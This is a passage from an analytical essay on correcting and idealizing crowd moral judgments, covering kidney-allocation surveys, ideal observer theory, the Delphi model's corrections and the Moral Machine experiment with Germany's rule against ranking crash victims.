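The surveys already include a little self-correction, since people's general views about what should count limited the features they could use to decide cases. Most would have objected to counting race, for instance, and the profiles left it out. But respondents took seven minutes on average, and nobody told them how patients with skin cancer in remission usually fare. Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They advise against using its weights in a real exchange and think whoever sets real priorities should be able to consult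 experts about matters like the cancer.

### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and partiality

The corrections that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose can all take the same statistical form. Suppose that a respondent compares patients A and B, and let *d*ⱼ be the difference between them on feature *j*. A common model gives each feature a weight βⱼ. To correct for ignorance, a researcher could inform a random half of the respondents and let the weights differ between the halves:

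log-odds of choosing A = Σ (βⱼ + *k* · γⱼ) · *d*ⱼ,

where *k* is 1 for informed respondents and 0 for the others, and γⱼ is the change that the information makes to the weight of feature *j*. Setting *k* to 1 for everybody predicts what they would all say if informed.

Suppose the weight on cancer in remission is −1.2 among uninformed respondents, and learning of a good prognosis raises it by 0.9. If two patients differ only in that one has cancer in remission, uninformed respondents give that patient the kidney 23% of the time and informed respondents 43%. The corrected record would contain the 43% figure.

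To address ignorance, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest giving different groups no information, some, a moderate amount or a lot. Whether the information is true is a factual question, but deciding whether it is relevant can require a moral judgment. They therefore count a changed judgment as an improvement only if the respondent also considers the new information relevant.

This condition requires researchers to know people's reasons, because a survey that records only choices can't distinguish people who make the same choice for different reasons. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Some wanted to count drinking and smoking because such habits might predict how a patient would treat the new kidney. Others held patients responsible for what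 they had already done, especially if someone had warned them. Evidence that former drinkers do well after a transplant should change the first group's view but not the second's.

A researcher can also steer people with true information. Survival rates or facts about the inheritance of alcoholism might make them kinder to drinkers, while a description of the patients still on the waiting list might do the opposite. Letting respondents ask for what they want to know would be safer. Several interviewees said they needed more information before they could decide.

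To detect confusion, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would present pairs of patients who differ in three, six or nine features. If a respondent puts great weight on waiting time when there are nine differences but none when there are three, the long list may have confused them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it may be hard to distinguish this from a sensible response to context. In the interviews, for example, one participant gave more weight to waiting time in one comparison than in another, and explained that the patients were closer in other respects, so waiting time could decide between them. A program that used only the choices might wrongly correct this reasonable policy.

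The surgeon's fondness for a patient would show up if he judged the same cases with and without the patients' names. Most people would agree that a surgeon should ignore such ties. But impartiality can't be required of everyone, because kidney exchanges depend on partial people, such as a husband who cares more about his wife than about strangers, and nobody proposes to correct him for that. In the standard model that Freedman and colleagues use, a donor in a pair gives a kidney only if the patient he or she came with receives one.

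Some interview participants worried that they favoured patients with dependents because they were parents themselves. This case is harder because they may have been biased, or they may have understood better than other people what a child loses when a parent dies.

| Correction | Data it needs | Moral premise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Choices by randomized groups with more and less information, and people's reasons | Which facts are relevant, unless respondents decide this themselves |
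| Confusion | The same choice with fewer and more details, and on different days | None for plain contradictions. Otherwise, that the added details should not affect a feature's weight |
| Partiality | Choices with and without a personal tie or something to gain | Which ties a judge may take into account |

The formula works equally well for influences that nobody would call errors. For example, *k* could be 1 for respondents who have met someone on dialysis and 0 for those who haven't. The researcher can then calculate how such a meeting changes people's judgments, but still has to decide whether it leaves them better informed or too emotional, and so whether to set *k* to 1 or 0 for everybody.

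This difficulty is smaller when people can reject the correction. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would train a program on hundreds of the surgeon's decisions. If its prediction agreed with his choice at 3 a.m., he could be more confident. If it didn't, he would have a reason to stop and think or ask a colleague, but the decision would remain his. Some critics fear that people who rely on such programs will lose the skill of judging for themselves and won't notice the programs' mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider these dangers exaggerated, though a surgeon who had stopped thinking for himself would be a poor check on the program.

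They also propose correcting surveys of the general public in this way and using the results to guide policy, which they call "Artificial Improved Democracy". The respondents would never see the verdicts attributed to them. A researcher could at least ask a sample of them whether they accept the corrected answers as their own.

### Is there a stable judgment to recover?

Predicting what people would think on reflection is easier if they have a settled view that tiredness or ignorance obscures. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, looked for such a view by asking the same people about 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. Three of the six were meant to be easy and three controversial. The researchers analysed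 responses from 19 people in their first study and 52 in their second, after dropping those who had answered fewer than half of the questions.

Respondents split almost evenly on one of the controversial pairs in the second study, choosing patient A over patient B 52.9% of the time. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese. After the transplant, A could work 20 hours a week and B could work 40.

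Boerstler and colleagues define a person's stability as the share of occasions on which the person made their more frequent choice. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% for each of the three easy pairs, but between 86% and 88% for the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time for each of the six pairs.

The 86% stability score should be compared with the 59% that someone would average by tossing a coin for each of 20 answers. The second study showed each repeated pair up to 20 times, and in 20 tosses one side nearly always comes up more often than the other. Judging from the average and spread of the scores for the pair described above, two randomly chosen answers from the same person would differ about one time in five. A hospital that surveyed people once would therefore record many answers that those people would have reversed on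 another day.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. People took longer on answers that differed from their usual choice, 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1 for this pair. The number of details can't be the whole explanation either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features and people still agreed with themselves 99% of the time.

The best predictor of whether people changed their answers was how close the two patients were by the respondent's own standards. The researchers estimated each person's weights from all of that person's choices, and found that people changed their answers more often when the weights gave the two patients similar totals (the rank correlation between stability and the gap between the totals was 0.54). Part of this correlation may be automatic, because the repeated answers helped determine the weights, and switching answers pushes the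 estimated gap towards zero. But the repeated pairs were a small part of the data, and it is unsurprising that people waver over close calls.

A person who wavers may have a stable judgment that the patients have equal claims, which a forced choice hides. The survey website of Sinnott-Armstrong's team offers a coin toss as a third answer, which should help to identify such people. The outcome still matters to the patients, and a hospital might prefer an open lottery to a record of people's passing moods.

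There is some evidence that people also changed their general approach. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of two sessions by the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%, so people resembled themselves only slightly more than they resembled strangers. Session models trained on answers generated from a fixed rule agreed on 88.6%, so even a perfectly consistent person would not have reached 100%. These figures probably understate the difference between people a little, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, which should reduce noise and make them agree more.

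In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were discussing it. Two changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but when faced with two patients, began to treat those hours as a sign of quality of life. Six participants said they were unsure of their decisions.

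That participant revised a general view in light of a case, as reflective equilibrium recommends. The procedure that Freedman and colleagues followed would have prevented this. A feature that people rule out at the start never appears in the cases, so they can't discover a use for it later.

Keswani and colleagues suggest that some people are inconsistent because they haven't formed stable preferences yet and are learning as they go. If so, a model trained on their early answers will not predict their considered view, because the data don't include the reasons that would change their minds. It would be better to collect judgments after people have discussed the problem. The researchers recommend adding short interviews to surveys, or borrowing from citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group deliberates on a policy. But discussion can itself influence people's answers, since a participant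 may take a request for reasons as a hint that their answer was wrong.

Half of the participants also used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not whether there were two instead of one. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. A program that adds up weights would misrepresent these people's actual judgments even before idealizing them.

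All these participants were Americans recruited online who had no kidney at stake, and the samples were small. Surgeons and patients may have firmer views. In the easy cases, where nobody needs help, people agree with each other and answer consistently, so a single survey is probably enough.

### Why should idealized judgments count?

The philosophical basis for this is ideal observer theory, which Roderick Firth set out in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). His observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine how everyone is affected. The observer also has no stake in the outcome and no feelings for particular people, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth held that calling an act wrong means that any such observer would disapprove of it. The observer's knowledge must exclude moral facts, because otherwise the theory would explain wrongness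 by appeal to someone who already knows what is wrong.

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who holds such a theory should care about the ideal conditions. The natural answer is that people judge better under them. Similarly, we check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch with a good battery is more likely to show the right time. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not matter, because whatever the watch showed would be correct.

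The same goes for the surgeon. If one of his patients really has the stronger claim, whatever he thinks, then sleep and a look at the charts will help him see which. But then the standard is that fact, and his idealized judgment is only a good way to detect it. If instead his judgment makes it true that a patient should get the kidney, it isn't clear why his judgment at noon should count for more than his judgment at 3 a.m.

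Idealizers might answer that without ideal conditions their theory would give absurd results, since whatever the groggy surgeon said would be right. Enoch finds this ad hoc because it shows that they need the ideal conditions to save the theory, but not that anything in the theory supports those conditions.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) defends idealization in theories on which a person's own attitudes determine what is good for them. In one example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. In another, someone would love pineapple but has never tasted it. A subjectivist can say that these people's attitudes matter and that information lets those attitudes respond to the real option. The woman wants a happy marriage to this man, and no such marriage is available. She needs the information to find out what she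 herself would favour, and this requires no independent fact about which marriages are valuable.

I find this reply convincing as a reason to correct for ignorance. A surgeon who has confused two charts has made a judgment about a patient who doesn't exist, and correcting the mistake helps him apply his own values. But the reply gives much less support to requiring impartiality. A surgeon who favours a friend may know everything about both patients and be clear about what he wants. If his attitudes set the standard, his preference for his friend is as much his own as any other. Ruling out that preference requires a further reason, and "a moral judge should be impartial" is a moral premise.

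Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked the different roles idealization can play. In his view, subjectivism does require idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

Another defence compares moral facts to colours. A tomato may be red only because it looks red to people, but we still judge its colour in normal light. So people's responses can settle a fact even if only responses under certain conditions count. But people disagree about how detached a moral judge should be, while they agree well enough about what normal light is. A hospital that prefers detached judges may give the kidney to a different patient than one that prefers sympathetic judges would.

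Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that people already reject ignorance and bias, which suggests a further reply, that we should idealize people's judgments because they want us to. Their wanting this gives the correction some authority. But the wish to judge impartially is itself one of their actual, unidealized attitudes, and so is their verdict about the kidney, so anyone giving this reply has to explain why the wish should prevail. The wish might be more stable than the verdict, and researchers could test whether it is. They shouldn't assume so, since the interviewees changed their general views about what matters as well as their verdicts.

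Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg avoid Enoch's challenge by treating the judgments of ideal observers as evidence of what is right and accepting that such observers could sometimes be mistaken. This natural answer fits the view that a record is noisy evidence of moral facts. It also means that appealing to people's own standards is no longer enough to establish what is right. If respondents would keep a prejudice even when fully informed, thinking clearly and impartial as they understood it, the corrected record would still be wrong.

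Idealized people might also disagree. Keswani and colleagues showed their participants a version of the close case described above, and 12 of the 20 chose patient A. One participant found the choice very difficult and decided by the years of life that each patient would gain, which favoured B. Another thought that the patients' advantages cancelled out and gave the kidney to A, who had waited longer. Neither participant had the facts wrong or stood to gain, and it is hard to see what further information would make them agree. On Firth's definition, giving the kidney to A is wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove. If ideal observers split as these two did, neither choice is wrong, but the hospital still has to decide which patient gets the kidney.

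## How did the Delphi researchers correct a model of crowd judgments?

The kidney study ranked only eight imaginary patients. Delphi, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, outputs a verdict on almost any everyday act described in a sentence. It labels "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. Nobody can check all such verdicts one at a time, so the researchers needed more general ways to correct them. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes two attempts, one that added more crowd judgments on selected topics and one that added moral rules.

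### Inside the Norm Bank

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgments. The researchers built it by converting existing datasets into questions and answers, mainly these four:

| Dataset | Items in the Norm Bank | What the original annotators supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | Rules of thumb, such as that it's rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. |
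| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with one moral and one immoral action, written to order |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | Ratings of whether social media posts are offensive or lewd |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | Judgments of short scenarios chosen to be uncontroversial |

The total overstates how many judgments people made. Social Chemistry contains about 292,000 rules of thumb, so each one became roughly five items on average. The researchers turned rules into questions, added background and reversed their meaning. For example, they reversed "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" to make "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", with the answer "No, it's ok". These variations help a model handle different wordings but add no new judgments.

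The conversion also changed what some labels meant. Annotators for Social Bias Frames judged whether a post was offensive, but the Norm Bank records that posting it is bad. In Moral Stories, an action counts as bad because its writer was asked for an immoral one. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object that the data mixes moral judgments with other kinds. For example, Delphi's output is "bad" for drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. Jiang and colleagues say they deliberately included a wide range of social norms because some moral psychologists see no coherent line between morality and convention. That is a fair reason to include table manners, but it doesn't cover health advice such as avoiding an allergen.

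The annotators were mostly educated white Americans, as far as the original datasets show. Delphi therefore labels eating with your left hand in India "normal," though people there consider it unclean.

The researchers kept the annotators' judgments as they were, but they included Social Bias Frames partly to counteract racism and sexism, so their choice of data was already a mild correction.

### What 92.8% agreement measured

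The researchers started from a version of Google's language model T5 that several of them had helped train on common-sense questions, and trained it further on the Norm Bank. They report that its answers to unseen examples agreed with crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time. This figure matches the average of two scores in the preprint, 91.2% for open-ended questions and 94.3% for yes/no questions. For both scores, three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, and the majority decided.

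Delphi also sorts acts into good, bad and "discretionary", meaning up to the individual. On this stricter test, it matched the Norm Bank's label 80.4% of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 40.6%. Delphi's score rises to 93.5% when "good" and "discretionary" count as the same answer, so most of its mistakes were about whether an acceptable act was also praiseworthy.

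The comparisons with other models are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, scored 60.2% without examples to imitate and 82.8% with 30 examples. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5% without examples. Jiang and colleagues concluded that general training doesn't fully equip a model to predict people's moral judgments. But Delphi had trained on more than a million items from the same source as the test, so it had also learned how these annotators tended to answer.

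The researchers also wrote 259 situations in which added details change the verdict, such as mowing the lawn at night "if you live in the middle of nowhere". Delphi scored 88.7% on these, 13.3 points higher than GPT-3 with three examples (75.4%). The paper reports a lead of 16.1 points because it compares Delphi with GPT-3 given 30 examples, which scored lower.

Delphi also made mistakes that few people would make. It called practising the drums okay at 12:15 p.m. and rude at 12:30. It also called torturing a cat "okay" if others didn't see it, and genocide okay "if it creates jobs". Removing errors like these brings the model closer to the crowd's judgments but doesn't correct any errors in those judgments.

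### Why begin with the crowd?

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on examples instead of programming it with principles, partly because principles conflict. Someone who lies to spare a loved one's feelings follows one common rule and breaks another, and neither rule determines which should prevail. Early AI researchers tried to write intelligence as logical rules, but their systems failed when real situations didn't fit the rules. Later systems succeeded by learning patterns from many examples.

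The preprint says that AI, at least in its current form, can't follow abstract directives as people can. The 2025 article says only that AI has difficulty applying abstract rules in complex situations. The weaker claim is more accurate, since chatbots now routinely follow written instructions, but it gives less reason to avoid starting with principles.

Their other reason was moral. Scientists who choose a system's principles impose their own values on its users, and the preprint says this isn't an appropriate role for scientists alone. Learning from many people's views of familiar cases leaves the researchers less to decide, though they admit they could not avoid value judgments altogether.

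The Delphi researchers present Delphi as a large-scale version of the procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951. It only partly resembles that procedure, because Rawls wanted considered judgments from competent judges, and the Norm Bank is not filtered for either. The researchers also expect a model of crowd judgments to absorb prejudices that the crowd shares. As a remedy, they suggest Rawls's later method, reflective equilibrium, but say that Delphi itself supplies only the judgments.

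If scientists shouldn't choose Delphi's principles at the start, it is unclear why they may choose principles to correct it afterwards. One possible answer is that they should use only principles with wide public support. Their test for prejudice used a document with a good claim to such support.

### Checking the model against human rights

The document was the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. The researchers drew 38 templates from it, such as "[people] have the right to own property", and filled each one with 213 identities, such as "women" or "homeless people", to produce 8,094 statements. A few templates described violations, such as people who "are tortured", so the correct response was to disagree. The researchers assumed that everybody has all these rights and counted every wrong answer as bias.

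The declaration is a constraint used here to grade the model's answers, not to change them. In the preprint, Jiang and colleagues accept that not everyone endorses it. Its ban on slavery, for example, excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. They still consider it a minimal and broadly acceptable standard.

Delphi got 105 of the statements (1.30%) wrong. The error rate was highest, at 6.07%, for identities such as "poor people" and "homeless people", and Delphi made no errors for gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people "should have" each right, the error rate fell to 0.19%, or 15 statements.

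The effect of the word "should" suggests that the original statements could be read in two ways. "People from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own" is true as a moral claim but false as a description of what North Korea allows. Jiang and colleagues say that this wording makes Delphi more likely to describe the world as it is. Some of the 105 errors may therefore have been accurate reports of injustice. The version with "should" is the better test of moral prejudice, though it leaves only 15 errors to study.

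Counting every wrong answer as bias causes another problem. If a model denied everybody the right to join a trade union, it would make 213 errors while treating all groups alike. (The researchers also note that some errors may come from misunderstanding the sentence, which they had no easy way to separate from prejudice.)

The test is too easy in another respect. Many people agree that everyone is equal before the law but still cross the street to avoid a black stranger. A perfect score on gender doesn't show that Delphi judges the same everyday conduct equally in men and women. A harder test would change only the person's gender in ordinary cases and check whether Delphi's judgment changed.

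### Delphi+: more answers on selected topics

Delphi's public website had received more than four million queries by the time of the 2022 preprint. For their first correction, the researchers selected 78,131 of them, including "black people walking towards you at night". About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race, and 30,000 other identities such as religion and nationality. The rest were common general queries.

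At least three annotators reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. Where annotators disagreed, the researchers kept the different answers. They then trained a new model, Delphi+, on the Norm Bank plus the roughly 200,000 resulting question-answer pairs.

On the human-rights test, the error rate fell from 1.30% to 0.68% with the original wording, and from 0.19% to 0.14% with "should". Agreement with the Norm Bank barely changed. The table shows where the errors occurred with the original wording. Its counts are calculated from the percentages that Jiang and colleagues report.

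| Identities | Statements | Delphi's errors | Delphi+'s errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of origin | 2,546 | 46 (1.81%) | 28 (1.10%) |
| Socio-economic status | 494 | 30 (6.07%) | 10 (2.02%) |
| Continent of origin | 304 | 9 (2.96%) | 7 (2.30%) |
| Nationality | 722 | 7 (0.97%) | 2 (0.28%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 798 | 5 (0.63%) | 1 (0.13%) |
| Disability | 1,026 | 4 (0.39%) | 4 (0.39%) |
| Politics | 190 | 2 (1.05%) | 1 (0.53%) |
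| Religion | 456 | 1 (0.22%) | 2 (0.44%) |
| Appearance | 494 | 1 (0.20%) | 0 |
| Gender, sexual orientation, personality | 1,064 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 8,094 | 105 (1.30%) | 55 (0.68%) |

Errors about religion rose from one statement to two, which may be chance. Socio-economic status and country of origin account for 38 of the net 50 errors removed. The 13,000 queries about gender could not improve the score, because Delphi had made no errors about gender. They may have improved its everyday judgments about women, which this test doesn't measure. When the statements included "should", errors fell only from 15 to 11.

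The researchers chose the topics, but the crowd still supplied the answers. Jiang and colleagues say that picking data to fill gaps in the Norm Bank approximates a top-down correction, but they also call the approach data-driven. They used no principle to overrule the annotators' judgments, so if the annotators had shared a prejudice against homeless people, training on their extra answers would have reinforced it in the model.

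The most likely reason the errors fell is that many of them never reflected the crowd's opinions. The Norm Bank contained little about some groups, so the model had to extrapolate, and its answers differed from those people gave when asked. Researchers can fix this kind of error without overruling anyone, so it makes sense to try that before adding rules. The test doesn't show whether the remaining 55 errors are also bad extrapolations or reflect prejudices that the annotators share.

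The annotators also saw Delphi's answer before giving their own, which probably made them more likely to accept it. This procedure should catch obvious mistakes better than subtle ones.

### The hybrid: adding ten rules

For the other correction, the researchers combined Delphi with ten principles based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert. Gert wanted to describe "common morality", the system that most thoughtful people implicitly use in everyday decisions. The principles forbid things like killing, causing pain and deceiving. Jiang and colleagues say they chose these principles to show that such a combination can work, without endorsing Gert's theory, and that other rules could replace them.

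Given an event such as "shooting a bear to save your child", the hybrid system works as follows:

1. GPT-3 rewrites the description in other words, and a parser splits it into parts ("shooting a bear" and "save your child").
2. Delphi gives a verdict on the original description, each paraphrase and each part.
3. Another model, COMET, generates common-sense inferences about the event, for example that a bear dies or that the person wanted to protect someone. A program counts words related to Gert's principles, and hand-written rules turn the counts into more verdicts.
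4. The system marks which verdicts conflict, and an optimizer decides which ones to keep. The majority of the verdicts it keeps becomes the answer.

The verdicts and the conflicts between them form what the researchers call a moral constraint graph. Each verdict is a node with the value 1 (good), 0 (neutral) or −1 (bad), and an edge joins each pair of nodes that conflict. The optimizer then solves

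maximize Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *x*ᵢⱼ, subject to *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ.

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the optimizer keeps node *i* and 0 if it drops it, and *w*ᵢ is the node's weight. The second sum covers the conflicting pairs. Each *x*ᵢⱼ is also 0 or 1, and the condition lets it be 1 unless the optimizer keeps both nodes. The optimizer's score is therefore the total weight of the nodes it keeps, plus one point for every conflict it avoids.

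Delphi's verdicts on the original description and the paraphrases have a weight of 3. Its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts from the rules have a weight of 1.

### How many rules does it take to overrule Delphi?

In a hypothetical example without paraphrases, Delphi labels it acceptable for a doctor to lie to a patient to keep her calm, while *k* nodes, each of weight 1, label the lie wrong. These nodes are consistent with one another, but each conflicts with Delphi's label.

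If the optimizer drops Delphi's verdict and keeps the *k* opposing nodes, it scores *k* for the nodes and *k* for the avoided conflicts, or 2*k* in total. If it keeps Delphi's verdict, it can score at most 3 + *k*. The optimizer is certain to drop Delphi's verdict only when 2*k* is greater than 3 + *k*, so *k* must be at least 4. With three opposing nodes, the scores are tied at 6.

When *k* is small, the answer under the published formula could depend on which of two equally good solutions the optimizer returns. Once the optimizer keeps Delphi's verdict, dropping an opposing node loses one point for the node and gains one for the avoided conflict, so the score stays the same. With two opposing nodes, keeping only Delphi's verdict scores 5, and so does keeping all three. But the final majority approves of the lie in the first case and condemns it by two to one in the second.

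Paraphrases make Delphi much harder to overrule. If Delphi also approved of two paraphrases, and all three of its verdicts conflicted with every opposing node, it would take at least ten opposing nodes to outweigh them.

The number of opposing nodes depends partly on programming decisions. The researchers implemented each principle in several ways, for instance once for the whole event and once for a part of it. Each version can add a node, so "do not deceive" might count once or four times. The hand-written rules also contain moral decisions. Under one rule, the verdict should be neutral if an event suggests protecting life more strongly than killing, so somebody had to decide when "do not kill" has an exception.

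Jiang and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on development data, which are cases set aside for adjusting a system before the final test. They did not argue that a crowd-based verdict should count three times as much as a rule. Crowdworkers probably labelled the development data too. If so, the weights that limited how far the rules could override crowd judgments were themselves chosen to match crowd judgments.

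### Did the rules correct the crowd?

The researchers tested the hybrid on morally charged queries from the public website that were difficult for Delphi. The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on these adversarial cases and 2.0% lower on a sample from the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues consider the gain worth the loss, because the graph also lets people see which verdicts led to the answer.

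Five annotators judged each adversarial case, and the majority's verdict became the gold label. A rule could therefore raise the score only by making the model agree with the majority more often, so correcting a prejudice that most annotators shared would have counted as a mistake. For the same reason, some of the 2.0% loss on the Norm Bank may come from rules that corrected the annotators' errors.

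It is also unclear how much of the gain came from Gert's rules. The reported comparison is between Delphi and the complete hybrid, which adds paraphrases and separate verdicts on parts of the question as well as the rules. In the published example, Delphi rates "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral and the hybrid corrects this to negative. But Delphi had already given negative verdicts on two paraphrases and on "mass genocide" alone, so asking it the question in several ways might have been enough to correct the error.

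In the experiment, the complete system predicted majority opinion better in hard cases. That is useful if the aim is to stop a model from approving of genocide, which the annotators never approved of. The correction resembles idealization more than overruling, since the corrected answer is still meant to be the crowd's. The experiment doesn't show whether Gert's principles would improve on the crowd's own judgments when the two conflict.

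The researchers have released their code, so others could run the hybrid without the rule nodes and measure the difference. To find out whether the rules should override the majority, they would also need cases where a rule conflicts with a clear majority's judgment, and some argument about which is right.

### Is a predicted verdict already a prescription?

Talat and colleagues object to the whole project. They argue that a moral judgment is inherently a claim about how the world ought to be, so a system that issues such judgments can't be merely descriptive. In their view, it creates and reinforces norms whatever its makers intend. They point out that the first paper on Delphi described a "moral textbook" for machines and suggested that Delphi could reason about equity and inclusion. A model that only described opinions would need no textbook, and its makers would have to show that it describes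 them better than surveys or behavioural experiments do.

They add that averaging suits questions like the weight of an ox, which someone can check on a scale, but not moral questions, on which a majority can be wrong. Their example is hostility to Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. They believe that ethical views develop through debate, in which people can challenge a norm and demand reasons for it. A model trained on past answers relies on majority opinion without letting anybody take part in such a debate.

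In the preprint, Jiang and colleagues reply by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's dominant moral views by country or region since 1981. They argue that people can read Delphi's outputs as they read the survey, which nobody thinks exists to enforce those views. They concede that people may still treat such a system as a moral authority. They warn users against this and support regulation to prevent misuse.

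The reply refutes the claim that every issued verdict is a prescription. A lawyer who predicts that a jury will say "guilty" hasn't endorsed the conviction. Delphi also isn't unique in reinforcing norms. A published survey could do so too, since the experiments with invented words like "phooshing" suggest that people draw moral conclusions from hearing what others approve of.

But survey results show who was asked, when, and how many gave each answer, while Delphi's output is just "it's wrong". A user can't tell from this whether 95% or 55% of annotators would agree, or that most of them were white Americans. An output such as "about 80% of these annotators would call this wrong" would be much more like a survey result.

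The comparison fits some uses of Delphi less well than others. In one experiment, a story-writing program proposed five possible next sentences at a time, and the researchers used Delphi's scores to choose one. The predicted judgments functioned like a standard for what should happen next in the story, rather than a report of public opinion. Human raters found the resulting stories more prosocial.

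The survey comparison also justifies only the uncorrected model. World Values Survey staff would not change a country's answers because the answers seemed prejudiced, or add a philosopher's principles to the results. Jiang and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they describe their aims as primarily descriptive, with some allowance for counteracting social bias. Once the researchers correct the output because a prejudice is wrong, they need a moral justification for the correction, and they can't provide one by saying that they are only reporting opinions.

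Talat and colleagues would rather machines made no moral judgments at all, however accurate. They compare AI safety to a seat belt, which protects people without any model of ethics. This is good advice where a specific safeguard is enough, but it is less useful to a hospital that must rank patients, because any ranking favours some of them, even if nothing in the software is called a moral judgment.

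They also worry that nobody is accountable for Delphi's verdicts. The crowdworkers answered other questions and have no control over how the model uses their answers, while its developers can say that it represents the public. The hybrid partly answers this complaint, because someone who disagrees with a verdict can look at the graph, find the rule that supported it and object to that rule. Jiang and colleagues mention that people could also change the rules to suit the system's purpose or their own moral preferences. A user who dislikes the rule against deception could then remove it, and the system doesn't determine whether they have the right to do so.

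## What happens when public preferences conflict with a rule against discrimination?

The Delphi experiment left open whether a rule should override a clear majority. Governments have had to make that choice, and in two cases they upheld the rule against discrimination. Germany forbade driverless cars to rank potential victims by personal features such as age, although millions of people playing an online game had favoured sparing the young. The US government rejected an Oregon plan that used a telephone survey to help decide which medical treatments the state would pay for. But some of the conflict came from how researchers and officials had turned people's answers into a policy.

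### Millions of choices about a crash

The Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, shows visitors a driverless car that can't avoid killing somebody, and they click on the outcome they prefer. In one dilemma, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories.

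Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a baby, an executive, a homeless person and a dog. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and two dealt with each of six features: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The program also randomly varied who would die if the car did nothing, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, enough to estimate the effect of each feature averaged over all the others.

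The measure of each effect is a difference between two probabilities. For age, it is

Δ*P* = P(spare the young) − P(spare the elderly) = 0.49.

Visitors spared the young about 75% of the time. Only the preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer were about as strong. In most countries, the probability of sparing higher-status characters was about 0.2 to 0.5 higher than the probability of sparing lower-status ones. One of the two groups always dies, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and people in those countries spared the higher-status characters roughly 60 to 75% of the time.

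Visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent the population of any country. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer. Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Some preferences were stronger in some of these groups than in others, but none reversed, so a more representative sample might well have favored the same choices. Preferences varied more by culture, with the preference for the young much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a group that included Latin America.

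The preference for people of higher status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Awad and colleagues suggest that regularly encountering inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may influence both a country's economy and its people's answers. The correlation can't show which explanation is right, but the first would give a researcher some reason to distrust the preference, since the fact that a society treats poor people worse doesn't justify letting them die first.

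### The German rule and its reasons

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 people to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the group, which also included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the head of the federation of consumer organizations. The ninth of the group's 20 rules strictly prohibits any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). Under the same rule, programming cars to reduce the number of people injured "may be justifiable".

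Both parts of the rule draw on constitutional law. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a power to shoot down hijacked airliners, holding that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others because doing so would treat them as mere instruments. The commission thought that programming a car in advance could be different, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it was in the interest even of those who later die. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who can't be identified beforehand but reduces everyone's risk of infection.

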